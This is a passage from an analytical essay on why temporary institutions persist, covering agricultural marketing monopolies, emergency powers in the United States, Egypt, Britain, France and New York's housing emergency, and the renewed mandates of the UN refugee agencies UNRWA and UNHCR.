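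The growers also asked for money to help them adjust, and the state offered A$14 million, A$10 million less than they had requested, according to PotatoPro's *Potato Industry Western Australia to be deregulated from July* (2016). Compensation of this kind is one way out of Tullock's transitional gains trap. No party opposed the repeal, and the corporation closed at the end of the year. The 1946 Act remained law until May 2021.

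The American raisin reserve, set up in 1949, let growers sell to private buyers, but in some years they had to hand over part of their crop to a committee without upfront payment. The aim was to raise the price of the raisins they kept. Justia's *Horne v. Dep't of Agriculture* (2015) says the government sold the reserved raisins outside the normal market or gave them away, and paid the growers whatever was left after expenses. In 2002–03 the committee took 47 per cent of each crop. If the reserve returned nothing, the price of the remaining 53 per cent had to be 89 per cent higher for growers to break even. The next year the committee took 30 per cent, and the price had to be 43 per cent higher.

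Any grower who kept the whole crop would get the higher price on all of it. Marvin and Laura Horne, who grew raisins in California, refused to hand over their share to the reserve. The government fined them $483,843.53 for the missing raisins and added a penalty of about $200,000, according to the Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation. In June 2015 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that the reserve was a taking of private property, for which the Constitution requires fair compensation. The justices disagreed about the remedy, but five of them excused the Hornes from paying the fine or the penalty. Lower courts had upheld the reserve for ten years, and observers did not expect the ruling to affect milk marketing or orders that fund crop advertising, according to Agri-Pulse's *Supreme Court holds raisin marketing order unconstitutional*.

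### Whether farmers earned more

The main argument for an export monopoly is that a single seller can charge more. When many exporters compete, a Japanese miller can play them off against one another, but a single exporter can hold back supply and charge each country as much as it will pay. This works only if buyers can't easily switch to other countries' wheat. Australia supplied about 16 per cent of the wheat traded worldwide in 1997–98, and the Productivity Commission's staff doubted that this gave it much power over prices. They added that using a licence to limit sales in the few high-paying markets could achieve the same thing without a monopoly on exports elsewhere.

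Canada had a stronger case because its wheat was unusual. Lavoie (2005), in *Price Discrimination in the Context of Vertical Differentiation*, used the board's confidential monthly prices in four export markets from 1982 to 1994 and found that the board could charge different prices in different markets because buyers did not regard American wheat as a full substitute. This is good evidence that the board had some market power, but it does not show that farmers gained after costs.

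Estimates of the net effect varied with who paid for them. A 1996 study sponsored by the Canadian Wheat Board used the board's private sales data, so outsiders could not check its finding that farmers gained C$13.35 a tonne. That year the economists Colin Carter and Al Loyns, working for the Alberta government, which opposed the monopoly, estimated that the system could cost farmers up to C$22.96 a tonne. The board correctly objected in *Hot topics* that they had not used its actual sales data, but it had kept that data private. Later estimates of the monopoly's value included one of C$400–500 million a year.

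Average prices also leave out what the board refused to buy. Carter and Ferguson (2019) calculate in *State Trading Deregulation and Prairie Durum Wheat Production* that in 2009–10 the board accepted only 52 per cent of the durum (the wheat used for pasta) that farmers offered it. Farmers had to store the rest or sell it cheaply as animal feed.

Abolition did not settle the argument because other things changed at the same time. Carter and Ferguson compared durum planting across 30 prairie districts from 2004 to 2016, allowing for weather and prices. They found that farmers planted about 15 per cent more durum after the monopoly ended, an increase of roughly 700,000 acres a year, and that planting shifted to the drier areas that suit the crop. Under the board, every elevator had to accept durum, even where it grew badly. The shift between districts is the more convincing result because comparing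 districts cancels out anything that affected the whole prairie in a given year. The 15 per cent rise is a before-and-after difference, so it may include such effects.

The evidence on prices is less favourable to abolition. The export basis, which is the gap between the price at the port and the price a farmer gets inland, had usually been around C$70 a tonne, according to the Manitoba Co-operator. It fell to C$53.49, the lowest in modern times, in the first year without the monopoly, then jumped to C$132.41 in 2013–14 after a record harvest. *The Economic Impacts of Elevated Export Basis Levels* (Gray 2015) attributes the wide gap to a shortage of export capacity and estimates that farmers lost between C$5 billion and C$6.5 billion over three crop years, depending on the assumptions.

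Opponents of abolition have cited these figures as the cost of losing the board, although *Prairie farmers seek answers to the $6.5 billion question* in Alberta Farmer Express points out that Gray's report does not mention the board. The board could not have moved more grain through the same railways and ports, but it might have changed who profited from the bottleneck. It sold grain at the port and returned the proceeds to farmers after costs, whereas grain companies could keep the wider margin.

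The change was calmer in Australia. In its first full season without the monopoly, the country exported 12.2 million tonnes of wheat to 41 countries, up from 17 the year before, and no accredited exporter went bankrupt. The Productivity Commission thought the change had gone remarkably smoothly, but its task was to improve the new system, not to compare it with the old one. Curwen, Mugera and White, in *Deregulation of the Australian Wheat Export Market*, looked for sudden breaks in Western Australian wheat prices between 2003 and 2010. They found two, neither when the monopoly ended, and suggested that traders had begun to adjust earlier.

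Pooling's effect on different regions was easier to see. According to a market analyst quoted by FarmingUK, Western Australian wheat sold for A$10–20 a tonne less than east-coast wheat before the first export licences and A$10–20 more afterwards. He concluded that the pool had favoured eastern growers. The weather may have caused part of the change, since eastern prices rise in a drought and fall back after a good harvest, but western growers had long been the most dissatisfied with the monopoly.

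### What ended each monopoly

| Monopoly or control | Years | What ended it | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian wheat, first board | 1919–20 | Government disbanded it | Nothing |
| Canadian wheat, second board | 1943–2012 | Hostile government won a majority | Voluntary company, later private |
| Australian wheat, domestic sales | 1939–1989 | Act of Parliament | Export monopoly |
| Australian wheat, bulk exports | 1939–2008 | Scandal, then a new government | AWB as a trader; a licensing agency |
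| Western Australian potatoes | 1946–2016 | Repeal with compensation | Nothing |
| US raisin reserve | 1949–2015 | Supreme Court ruling | Rest of the raisin marketing order |

Growers were divided before both wheat monopolies ended, as the arithmetic of pooling would predict, but these divisions alone did not end either one. Canadian dissenters campaigned for about thirty years, and most farmers who voted in 2011 still wanted the wheat monopoly. That majority may be misleading because it counts farmers rather than wheat. In Australia in 2005–06, a tenth of growers produced almost half of the wheat, and half of growers produced less than a tenth of it. If Canadian farms were similarly unequal, most farmers could have wanted to keep the pool even though those who wanted to leave grew most of the wheat.

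In 1993 a court protected the Canadian barley monopoly because ministers had tried to change it by regulation when the law required an Act of Parliament. Parliament could still have passed one. The ruling that ended the American raisin reserve rested on the Constitution, so legislation could not reverse it. The government could bring back the reserve only by paying growers for the raisins, and the reserve had been affordable largely because growers handed them over for nothing.

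## Emergency powers and wartime controls that became permanent

The Canadian and Australian wheat monopolies lasted partly because farmers defended them. Emergency powers can often last without outside support, since the government that holds them usually decides whether to renew them. Some governments have kept such powers by renewing them on schedule, and others by copying them into ordinary law. New York City still has rent regulation that began in the Second World War, because the law ties it to a housing shortage that has never ended.

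### Four American emergencies that nobody had ended

In 1972 the US Senate created a committee to study how to end the national emergency that President Harry Truman had declared in December 1950, during the Korean War. Its members knew of no other, but the committee found three more still in effect. Franklin Roosevelt had declared one in March 1933 over the banking crisis, and Richard Nixon had declared one in 1970 over a postal strike and another in 1971 over currency and trade. The Senate Special Committee on the Termination of the National Emergency (1973) concluded that the country had been in a declared emergency for forty years.

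Each declaration activated powers that Congress had scattered through other laws, such as powers to seize property, control transport and restrict travel. Nobody had a full list, so the committee's staff searched a computerized copy of the federal code, which the Air Force kept in Colorado, for words such as "invasion" and "national defense". They sifted several thousand results by hand and identified 470 provisions.

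Presidents had meanwhile found new uses for the old declarations. In 1968 Lyndon Johnson used emergency powers to limit American investment abroad, and three years later Nixon cited the same authority to suspend a law on construction wages. Truman's Korean War declaration also gave presidents powers that they used in Vietnam without asking Congress, according to Little (2025), in *What Is a National Emergency, and How Often Do Presidents Declare Them?*

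The banking emergency of 1933 lasted because a declaration stayed in force until someone ended it, and the senators who might have done so did not know it existed. No lobby had fought to keep it. The committee, by then renamed the Senate Special Committee on National Emergencies and Delegated Emergency Powers (1976), blamed Congress for handing over power without ever examining the cumulative effect.

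### The National Emergencies Act and the two-thirds problem

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 cancelled the powers that rested on the four old declarations, effective two years later. A new emergency now lapses on its anniversary unless the president publishes a notice in the preceding 90 days to continue it. The Act also required each house of Congress to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending the emergency.

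The strongest check in the National Emergencies Act of 1976 was Congress's power to end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which required a majority vote in each house. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, stresses that this gave Congress a ready way to stop a president.

The Supreme Court ended this power in 1983 in *INS v. Chadha*. The case concerned Jagdish Chadha, a former student whom the government had allowed to stay in the United States before the House of Representatives voted to deport him. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing legislation through both houses and presenting it to the president, who may veto it. Congress therefore replaced the concurrent resolution in 1985 with a joint resolution that becomes law, according to a note in the U.S. Code.

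If every member votes, a president who vetoes a resolution to end an emergency needs the support of only 34 of the 100 senators, or 146 of the 435 members of the House, to keep the emergency in force. Under the original Act, the president would have needed at least half of one chamber.

Congress has seldom used even the weaker check. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025), the Senate Foreign Relations Committee carried out two of the six-monthly reviews in 1980, both on Iran, under Frank Church, who had co-chaired the inquiry that led to the Act. The Service found no public record of another such discussion until 2005. By February 2025 members had introduced 16 resolutions to end an emergency. Only one had become law, ending the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, a month before President Joe Biden had planned to end it.

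A simple majority in Congress is not enough to end an emergency when the president resists. In 2019 both houses voted to end Donald Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but they lacked the two-thirds needed to override his veto, according to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*. The House fell 38 votes short. In April 2025 the Senate voted 51 to 48 to end the emergency behind Trump's tariffs on Canada, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (2026). The House passed a similar resolution by 219 to 211 in February 2026, but Fortune (2026) called that vote "largely symbolic" because a veto was certain to follow.

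The Supreme Court stopped the tariffs nine days later, ruling that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the 1977 law used for most American sanctions, did not authorize them. The ruling limited what a president can do in an emergency but did not change the president's freedom to declare one.

### Renewing the Iran emergency 47 times

President Jimmy Carter declared an emergency on 14 November 1979, ten days after Iranian students seized the US embassy in Tehran, and froze the Iranian government's property. Iran released the hostages in January 1981. Every president since has renewed the emergency each year, and Trump made the 47th renewal on 3 November 2026.

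The White House notice *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026) extends the emergency because relations with Iran "have not yet normalized" and the two governments are still carrying out the agreements that freed the hostages. Those agreements created a tribunal in The Hague for claims between the two countries, and it has not yet finished its work. A separate emergency, declared in 1995, covers Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups. The president renewed it in March 2026 (Federal Register, 2026).

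Elizabeth Goitein, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, gave Little a simpler explanation. The hostage crisis is over, but the United States still wants the sanctions it began under the 1979 declaration. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a president must declare an emergency before imposing sanctions and keep it in force to maintain them. Goitein writes in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (2025) that presidents have treated this law as a general sanctions power since 1977 and that Congress has largely accepted this. The sanctions may be good policy, but a president has to call a long-running dispute an emergency every year to continue them, which has made the annual deadline a formality.

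By 24 June 2026 presidents had declared 91 emergencies under the Act, and at least 47 were clearly still in force, going by the status notes in the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026). Several others are hard to classify, and The Preamble counts 48. According to Little, a further emergency was declared over the summer, about foreign-made equipment for the power grid. In September Trump renewed the emergency declared after the attacks of 11 September 2001 (Zhang, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*, 2026). That emergency lets the president call up reservists and keep soldiers past the end of their contracts.

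These totals exaggerate how long a typical emergency lasts. The Brennan Center lists 30 emergencies declared between 1979 and January 2001, and only six were still in force in June 2026. Presidents ended the one over South Africa in 1991 and the one over Haiti in 1994. Others lapsed, including the swine-flu emergency of 2009, which nobody appears to have ended or continued.

Some of the endings were formalities, since presidents had repeatedly declared emergencies over export controls to cover gaps after Congress let the ordinary law expire. But presidents sometimes give up a power they no longer want. Barack Obama ended the emergency over Burma in 2016, when the army seemed to be handing over power, and Joe Biden declared a new one in 2021 after a coup. That suggests the sanctions met a real need and that ending an emergency does not prevent a president from acting later.

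More recent emergencies have lasted longer. Of the 14 that presidents declared between June 2001 and June 2008, nine lasted at least 18 years.

### Egypt's emergency law

Renewing emergency powers every one or three years is a weak check when the legislature does not oppose the president, as in Egypt. After soldiers assassinated President Anwar Sadat in October 1981, the government declared a state of emergency under a 1958 law. The police could detain people without charge, officials could censor newspapers, and the president could send civilians to special courts with no ordinary right of appeal. Egypt had also been under emergency rule from 1967 until 1980, so the break lasted only about a year and a half.

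Egypt's parliament, which President Hosni Mubarak's party controlled, renewed the emergency for up to three years at a time. Mubarak promised in his 2005 election campaign to replace it with an anti-terrorism law, but the government renewed the emergency in 2006 and 2008, saying the new law was not ready. The last renewal, in 2010, limited the powers to terrorism and drug cases, at least on paper. The emergency lapsed on 31 May 2012, more than a year after an uprising removed Mubarak.

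Egypt's military-backed government declared another emergency in August 2013, which lasted about three months, and President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi declared a nationwide one in April 2017 after bombings at two churches. A new constitution limited an emergency to three months, with one three-month extension, but it did not stop the government from declaring a new one, so Sisi's government let each emergency expire after six months and declared another shortly afterwards.

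Sisi announced in October 2021 that he would not renew the emergency. Within days parliament amended ordinary laws to give the army a permanent role in guarding public facilities and to let military courts try people accused of offences against them. These changes suggest that he lost little by ending the emergency, because ordinary law now provided some of its main powers.

### From temporary Act to ordinary law in Britain

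On 21 November 1974, bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act eight days later, after a single overnight sitting in the House of Commons. It banned the Irish Republican Army (IRA) and let the police hold a suspect for 48 hours, and for up to five more days with the Home Secretary's approval. Ministers could also bar people from Great Britain without trial. Roy Jenkins, the Home Secretary who introduced the bill, called the powers draconian.

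The powers in Britain's Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act 1974 were to lapse after six months unless Parliament renewed them. Parliament did so, then replaced the Act in 1976, 1984 and 1989 with new versions that needed renewal every year. In 1983 an official review by Lord Jellicoe recommended dropping "Temporary Provisions" from the title. Labour, which had introduced the law, voted against renewal for more than a decade after that, but the Conservative majority won every vote.

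By the late 1990s the IRA's campaign was ending, so the original reason for the temporary law was fading. But in 1996 a senior judge, Lord Lloyd, had recommended a permanent law covering all terrorism, partly because he expected threats from elsewhere to continue. The Labour government followed most of his advice in the Terrorism Act 2000, which came into force in February 2001, seven months before the attacks on New York and Washington. It remains the core of British terrorism law, and ministers used it in July 2025 to ban the protest group Palestine Action.

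Under the permanent law, a judge rather than a minister had to approve detention beyond 48 hours. Parliament also left out the power to bar people from Great Britain, which ministers had already allowed to lapse in 1998. But the new definition of terrorism was much broader and covered political, religious and ideological causes anywhere in the world. Lloyd argued, reasonably, that legislators write a permanent law with more care than one they pass in a week and keep renewing. However, opponents of a permanent law no longer get a yearly vote.

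### France tries the same powers with an end date

France declared a state of emergency on the night of 13–14 November 2015, when gunmen and bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris. It used a 1955 law written for the war in Algeria. The law lets the government declare an emergency for twelve days, and only Parliament can extend it. The police could search homes without a judge's warrant, and the interior minister could confine people to their homes.

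Parliament extended the emergency six times, the first time by 551 votes to 6 in the National Assembly. In May 2016 legislators dropped the power to search homes, and on 14 July President François Hollande announced that the emergency would end that month. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. Parliament extended the emergency for six months and restored the search power. The attack had happened while the emergency was still in force, but few politicians would want to repeat Hollande's announcement.

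Emmanuel Macron's government ended France's state of emergency on 1 November 2017, two days after Macron signed a law that put milder versions of four emergency powers into ordinary law. Officials could still set up security zones around events, close places of worship, restrict a suspect's movements and search homes. But a judge now had to authorize a home search, and a suspect under restrictions could move around a whole municipality instead of staying at home for part of each day.

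Parliament gave the four powers an expiry date of 31 December 2020 because critics feared that the emergency would become permanent. It extended them by seven months, citing the pandemic, and made them permanent in July 2021. They remain in force. By 2021 opponents had lost their best argument, the powers' association with an emergency, and the interior ministry had three years of cases to cite in the powers' favour. The expiry date led to official reports on how the police used each power. But the government both wrote those reports and held the powers, so the trial period was a weak test of whether ordinary criminal investigation would have worked as well.

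### New York's housing emergency

In November 1943 the federal government froze rents in New York City at their level of the previous March, because war work had drawn people to the cities while builders were short of labour and materials. The federal government phased out its controls after the war, but New York State took over the city's in 1950. The city now has two systems. The original rent control covers fewer than 30,000 homes, mostly occupied by tenants who moved in before July 1971 or by relatives who inherited the tenancy. Rent stabilization, which began in 1969, covers about a million apartments, and a city board sets their yearly rent increases.

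New York City's rent control and rent stabilization both depend on a declared housing emergency. Under a state law of 1974, the City Council may declare one if no more than 5 per cent of rental homes are vacant, and must end it if the rate rises above that. A survey about every three years measures the rate as the share of rental homes, occupied or available, that are vacant and available to rent. It leaves out empty homes that are off the market because the owner is renovating them or holding them back. No survey since the first, in 1965, has found a rate above 5 per cent.

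| Survey | Available homes | All rental homes | Vacancy rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about 103,000 | 2.27 million | 4.54% |
| 2023 | about 33,000 | 2.36 million | 1.41% |

The emergency nearly ended after the 2021 survey, because many residents had left during the pandemic. The Council would have had to end it if roughly 10,500 more of the city's rental homes had been on the market. Two years later, the shortfall was about 85,000. The Council declared the emergency again in 2024, this time until 1 April 2027, so the city needs another survey before then.

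The vacancy test uses a number from outside the political argument, and that number does track scarcity, but the regulation may help to keep it low. Tenants who pay less than the market rent have a good reason to stay, and their apartments do not count as vacant while they do. The economists Rebecca Diamond, Tim McQuade and Franklin Qian studied an extension of rent control in San Francisco and found that tenants were more likely to stay at their addresses and that landlords reduced the supply of rental housing by 15 per cent. It is uncertain how much of New York's shortage regulation causes, because the city also builds few homes for its size, and most apartments built since 1974 are exempt from stabilization unless the owner accepted a tax benefit.

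Tenants defend the system, and about two-thirds of the city's households rent. Zohran Mamdani became mayor in January 2026 after promising to freeze rents in stabilized apartments. Landlords' groups oppose the system and argue that low rents leave owners unable to pay for repairs, but the Supreme Court declined to hear their constitutional challenges in 2024. Tullock's trap also works differently here, because recent buyers paid prices that already reflected the regulated rents and would get a windfall from repeal. Sitting tenants, many of them old or on low incomes, would lose from repeal, and they have organized for decades.

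State legislators could also have ended the system, because the state's rent laws expired every few years. Tenants and landlords lobbied them before each deadline, which landlords used to win concessions such as the removal of expensive apartments from stabilization. In 2019 a Democratic legislature repealed those concessions and abolished the expiry dates. The vacancy test remains, and the city has passed it every time.

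### Whether renewal votes restrain governments

Most constitutions allow some form of emergency rule, so researchers can compare countries that use it with those that do not. Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 per cent more likely to erode during a state of emergency. This does not prove that emergency powers cause the erosion, because leaders who intend to weaken the courts or the press may declare an emergency as a first step, and a crisis bad enough to justify one can itself harm a democracy. Lührmann and Rooney also measured decline during emergencies, not whether the powers ever ended.

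Defenders of renewal votes can point to powers that did end:

- In 2006 the British Parliament let the police hold terrorism suspects for 28 days without charge, subject to annual renewal. In January 2011 a new government let the power lapse, and the limit went back to 14 days.
- The US Congress gave several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 an expiry date. It renewed them repeatedly but narrowed one in 2015, after Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed the mass collection of phone records. Three provisions expired in March 2020 when the two houses could not agree on terms.
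- France declared a state of emergency in New Caledonia, its Pacific territory, during riots in May 2024. The government did not ask Parliament to extend it, and it ended after the first twelve days.

In the British and American cases, the powers would lapse if the government or Congress did nothing, so opponents did not need a majority to repeal them. A renewal vote also forces ministers to publish figures and answer questions, and may lead them to use a power more sparingly, although that effect is hard to observe.

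Under the National Emergencies Act, an emergency lapses by default, but the president alone can renew it with a one-page notice, so the person who wants the powers also decides whether to extend them. EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026) reports a proposal by the law professors Ilya Somin and Joshua Braver for short expiry periods and a requirement that Congress approve emergency powers. A president would then need a majority in both houses to keep an emergency in place, whereas Congress now needs two-thirds of both to end one.

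Such a vote would probably end emergencies like the one behind the Canadian tariffs, which majorities in both houses had voted against. It might have little effect on the sanctions on Iran, which have wide support in Congress. Egypt's parliament voted to renew its emergency for three decades because the president's party controlled it, and French legislators voted six times to extend an emergency that few of them would have dared to end. A required vote can stop a power that most legislators dislike, but it protects much less against one they are afraid to oppose.

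## The UN refugee agencies and their renewed mandates

The UN General Assembly renewed the mandates of two refugee agencies for even longer than Egypt renewed its state of emergency. No government controls the Assembly as Egypt's president controlled his parliament, since each state has one vote and none has a veto. The UN Relief and Works Agency for Palestine Refugees in the Near East (UNRWA) dates from 1949, and the Assembly still renews its mandate for short terms. The Office of the UN High Commissioner for Refugees (UNHCR), which looks after most of the world's other refugees, opened in 1951 with a three-year term, and the Assembly removed its time limit in 2003.

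### Eighteen months of relief and works

The 1948 war over the founding of Israel left roughly three-quarters of a million Palestinians as refugees. In December 1949 the UN General Assembly voted 47 to 0, with six abstentions, to create UNRWA. The founding resolution, *Assistance to Palestine Refugees*, set out a budget that was meant to run down. Planned spending for 1950 was $20.2 million on direct relief, mainly food, and $13.5 million on public works such as roads, terraces and irrigation. For the first half of 1951 it was $21.2 million on works and nothing on relief.

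Direct relief was to stop by 31 December 1950 unless the Assembly decided otherwise, and funding for works projects ran only to 30 June 1951, about 18 months after the vote. The new agency was to discuss with governments in the region what they would do once international aid ended, but the resolution set no end date for the agency itself.

The plan came from the Economic Survey Mission, a UN team of economists who wanted to develop the host countries' economies and settle the refugees there. A separate UN body, the Conciliation Commission, was supposed to negotiate a political settlement. The Israeli research institute INSS (2020) calls the relief agency UNRWA a product of that commission's failure. The commission stopped functioning within a few years, which left UNRWA waiting for a settlement that no other UN body was working towards.

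The UN General Assembly extended relief for Palestine refugees four weeks before it was due to end. In *Assistance to Palestine Refugees* (1950), adopted on 2 December, it acknowledged that relief "cannot be terminated" as planned and that governments had not contributed enough to pay for the programme. It approved relief until June 1952 and asked for $30 million for a new fund to re-establish refugees permanently, through return or resettlement.

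### From public works to schools

The works programme largely failed. By 1957 only 24,000 refugees had become fully self-supporting and 933,000 still depended on the agency, according to *UNRWA and the Refugees* (al Husseini 2010). Money was short, but the main obstacle was political. In resolution 194 of December 1948, the Assembly had declared that refugees who wished to return home and live in peace should be able to do so. Many refugees believed that taking a job in Jordan or Lebanon meant giving up that claim. Some refused to take part, and others attacked the agency's local staff or demonstrated against resettlement. The host governments had agreed to the schemes but gave them little help.

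UNRWA took over classes that refugee teachers had started before it opened. According to Palquest's *UNRWA's Education System*, the agency had 61 schools in 1950 and 386 in 1958. That year the Assembly asked the agency's director to plan education and vocational training, which the agency had already been promoting for two or three years. Education became its largest programme in 1960 according to Palquest, or by 1970 according to al Husseini. It now takes 60 per cent of the core budget and serves more than half a million pupils. The agency also runs 141 clinics. In 1982 UNRWA limited food rations to the poorest families, despite protests from refugees, Arab governments and its own staff.

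UNRWA redefined its mission when it turned to education, and it did so before its founders told it to. But the refugees wanted schools too, and the agency's backers had conflicting reasons for approving. American officials hoped that trained young people would resettle elsewhere, while the refugees saw education as a way to improve their lives without surrendering their claim to return. Al Husseini finds similarly mixed motives behind the agency's survival. The United States valued it as a barrier to communism. The host governments got services they would otherwise have had to provide, and could blame the agency when things went wrong. The refugees treated it as proof that the world still owed them a solution.

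### Staff, host governments and a planned handover

UNRWA employs about 31,500 people, and 90 per cent of them are Palestine refugees, according to the United Nations' *UNRWA Strategic Assessment* (2025). It is the second-largest employer in Jordan, after the government, and the largest in Gaza, where it has nearly 13,000 staff. Economists who blame staff for the persistence of public bodies usually assume that staff and beneficiaries are different people. But an UNRWA teacher who defends the agency may be protecting a salary, a child's school place and a political claim at once, so knowing who argues for renewal reveals less about their motives than it would elsewhere.

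UNRWA once prepared to close. After Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization signed the Oslo accords in the 1990s, the agency moved its headquarters from Vienna to Gaza. It tied salaries to local pay scales so that a Palestinian government could take over its staff, put new teachers on short contracts and calculated the cost of severance. Managers determined to keep the agency alive would probably not have done this. The peace talks failed, and the handover never took place.

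Severance for the whole staff would now cost about $278 million, and the agency has no reserve to pay it. It also has no one to hand its schools to. Jordan told the UN reviewers that it rejected any transfer, and Lebanon said it could not take on the work. At the UN in December 2025, Syria's delegate objected to moving the agency's responsibilities to host states (United Nations, 2025). Keohane argued that states keep institutions because replacing them is expensive. Here, the host governments would bear much of that expense, while foreign donors pay to keep the present arrangement.

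### A three-year office for Europe's refugees

UNHCR began work on 1 January 1951, mainly to give legal protection to Europeans uprooted by the Second World War and its aftermath. It took over part of the work of the International Refugee Organization, which closed in 1952. Governments wanted a small agency, so the UN General Assembly gave it a budget of about $300,000 for its first year and barred it from appealing for money without permission. The 1951 Refugee Convention, the treaty that defines who is a refugee, covered only people who had fled because of events before 1 January 1951, and states could choose to apply it only to events in Europe.

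In 1953 the General Assembly extended UNHCR's mandate for five years from the start of 1954. In November 1956 Soviet troops crushed an uprising in Hungary, and about 200,000 people fled to Austria and Yugoslavia. The Refugee Convention covered only people who had fled because of events before 1951, but UNHCR's lawyers argued that the real cause was the communist takeover of the late 1940s, and governments accepted this. Most of the Hungarians soon moved on to other countries.

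That reasoning could not cover Algerians who fled to Tunisia and Morocco during their war of independence against France, so the Assembly passed resolutions that allowed the High Commissioner to help them. Wars and the end of colonial rule then displaced people across Africa, including in Rwanda, Congo and the Portuguese colonies, and by the end of the 1960s the office was spending about two-thirds of its programme money there. The 1967 Protocol to the Convention removed the 1951 cut-off date and, for most states, the option of limiting the treaty to Europe. UNHCR's own statute already allowed it to protect people who fled later events, so the Protocol mainly brought governments' duties into line with work the office was already doing.

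The Assembly renewed UNHCR every five years until December 2003. A committee had agreed by consensus the month before to drop the time limit, and UNHCR's news report quoted a description of the limit as "anachronistic". The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Implementing actions proposed by the United Nations High Commissioner for Refugees* (2004), continues the office "until the refugee problem is solved". In place of a renewal vote, the High Commissioner includes a strategic review in the annual report every ten years.

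Until 2003, opponents could have ended UNHCR by preventing a majority for renewal, whereas since then they have needed a majority to close it. The change probably made little practical difference, because nobody seriously expected the renewals to fail. Instead of expiring on a set date, the mandate now lasts until the refugee problem is solved, which no generation so far has come close to achieving.

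### Dependence on voluntary money

Both agencies are funded mainly by voluntary contributions. UNRWA gets 9.5 per cent of its core budget from the UN's regular budget, chiefly for international staff, and must raise the rest. The Assembly decides whether UNRWA may continue, but the United Nations assessment found that it has consistently renewed the mandate without a matching discussion of the budget. A government can therefore vote for renewal without giving money, and one that opposes renewal and is outvoted can still withhold its contribution.

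The United States, for many years UNRWA's largest donor, has withheld funding from the agency more than once. In August 2018 the Trump administration stopped contributing and called UNRWA's operations "irredeemably flawed" (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The Congressional Research Service's *UN Relief and Works Agency for Palestine Refugees in the Near East* lists US contributions of $359 million in 2017, $65 million in 2018, nothing in 2019 or 2020, and $318 million in 2021. The Biden administration, which had restored the money, paused it in January 2024 after Israel accused 12 of the agency's employees of joining the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023. UN investigators examined 19 employees. In nine cases they found evidence that, if authenticated, could indicate involvement. In the other ten they found too little evidence or a mistaken identity.

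An agency that depends on donations can keep its mandate for decades while its services shrink. Funding cuts have not made UNRWA easier to close. Its spending per refugee fell by about a third in the 1990s, and al Husseini found that the cuts made refugees insist more strongly on its political role as guardian of their rights. UNHCR also depends on donations, and in 2025 it announced that it would cut about 3,500 posts after donors reduced their contributions.

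### UNRWA in 2026

In December 2025 the General Assembly extended UNRWA's mandate to 30 June 2029 by 151 votes to 10, with 14 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts 40 Fourth Committee (Special Political and Decolonization) Texts*. The United States abstained on the previous renewal in 2022 but this time joined Israel in voting against. In November 2026 an Assembly committee backed the agency's operations again by 143 votes to 9, with 20 abstentions. The United States objected that the text did not address wider peace efforts and structural reform, and Israel questioned the UN's impartiality, according to Federalna's *Komitet UN-a velikom većinom usvojio nacrte rezolucija o UNRWA-i* (2026).

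The votes to renew UNRWA's mandate have not brought enough money to carry it out. Donors and the UN budget provided $829 million in 2025, about a quarter of the $3.3 billion the agency said it needed, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for financial resources to support relief agency* (2026). By July 2026 UNRWA faced a cash shortfall of about $100 million and had already cut its service hours by 20 per cent, which reduced the pay of most local staff.

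Israel has meanwhile tried to end UNRWA's work in the territory it controls, which could leave the agency with a secure mandate that it cannot carry out. Two laws that took effect in January 2025 forbid Israeli officials to deal with UNRWA and ban it from areas that Israel considers its own, including East Jerusalem. Israel tightened the laws that December. The agency's headquarters in East Jerusalem was demolished in January 2026 (Arab News' *UN member states back UNRWA at General Assembly amid ‘untenable’ status quo* (2026)), and the committee's November text also condemns the seizure of a training centre at Kalandia, in the West Bank. According to that text, Israeli attacks have killed nearly 400 UNRWA employees since October 2023 (Aristegui Noticias' *ONU apoya continuidad de ayuda a refugiados palestinos hasta 2029* (2026)).

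### Whether the agency prolongs the refugee problem

UNRWA's critics say it prolongs the problem it was set up to relieve. *The U.S. Should Permanently Stop All Funding to UNRWA*, from the Israeli think tank JCFA, argues that the agency has no mandate to resettle refugees and registers their descendants indefinitely. The agency had 957,000 people on its rolls in 1950 and has about 5.9 million today, nearly all of them born after the 1948 war. *Operations of the United Nations Relief and Works Agency for Palestine Refugees* (2025), from UN Watch, a group that monitors the UN for bias against Israel, calls a separate agency for Palestinians an anomaly.

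Defenders reply that the problem persists for lack of a settlement, which UNRWA has no power to negotiate. The refugees' claims under resolution 194 are older than the agency and would remain if it closed, and the Refugee Convention would then in principle cover the people it serves. According to the United Nations assessment, UNHCR also recognizes the children of refugees in other long-running cases, on the principle that families should keep the same status. In one such case, UNHCR reported in 2003 that some 165,000 refugees from Western Sahara had been living in camps in Algeria for over 25 years.

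The comparison with UNHCR supports UNRWA's defenders on descent but helps them less on citizenship. Under the Refugee Convention, people normally stop being refugees when they acquire a new nationality and its protection. UNRWA has no such rule. Jordan has 2.4 million registered Palestine refugees, and all but about 200,000 are Jordanian citizens. Applying the Convention's rule would remove about 2.2 million people from the rolls, more than a third of the total. Defenders can fairly answer that a Jordanian passport does not settle a claim to a lost house, and that UNRWA's list covers eligibility for its services, not legal status. But in that case, the 5.9 million total is a poor measure of how many people still need protection as refugees.

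Critics also compare staff numbers. *The UN’s Palestinian Refugee Agency*, from the Center for Immigration Studies, an American group that favours lower immigration, gives figures that work out to one employee for about 200 refugees at UNRWA and one for about 1,560 at UNHCR. However, three-quarters of UNRWA's staff work in education, and without them its ratio is one to about 790. UNHCR generally relies on host governments and partner organizations for schools.

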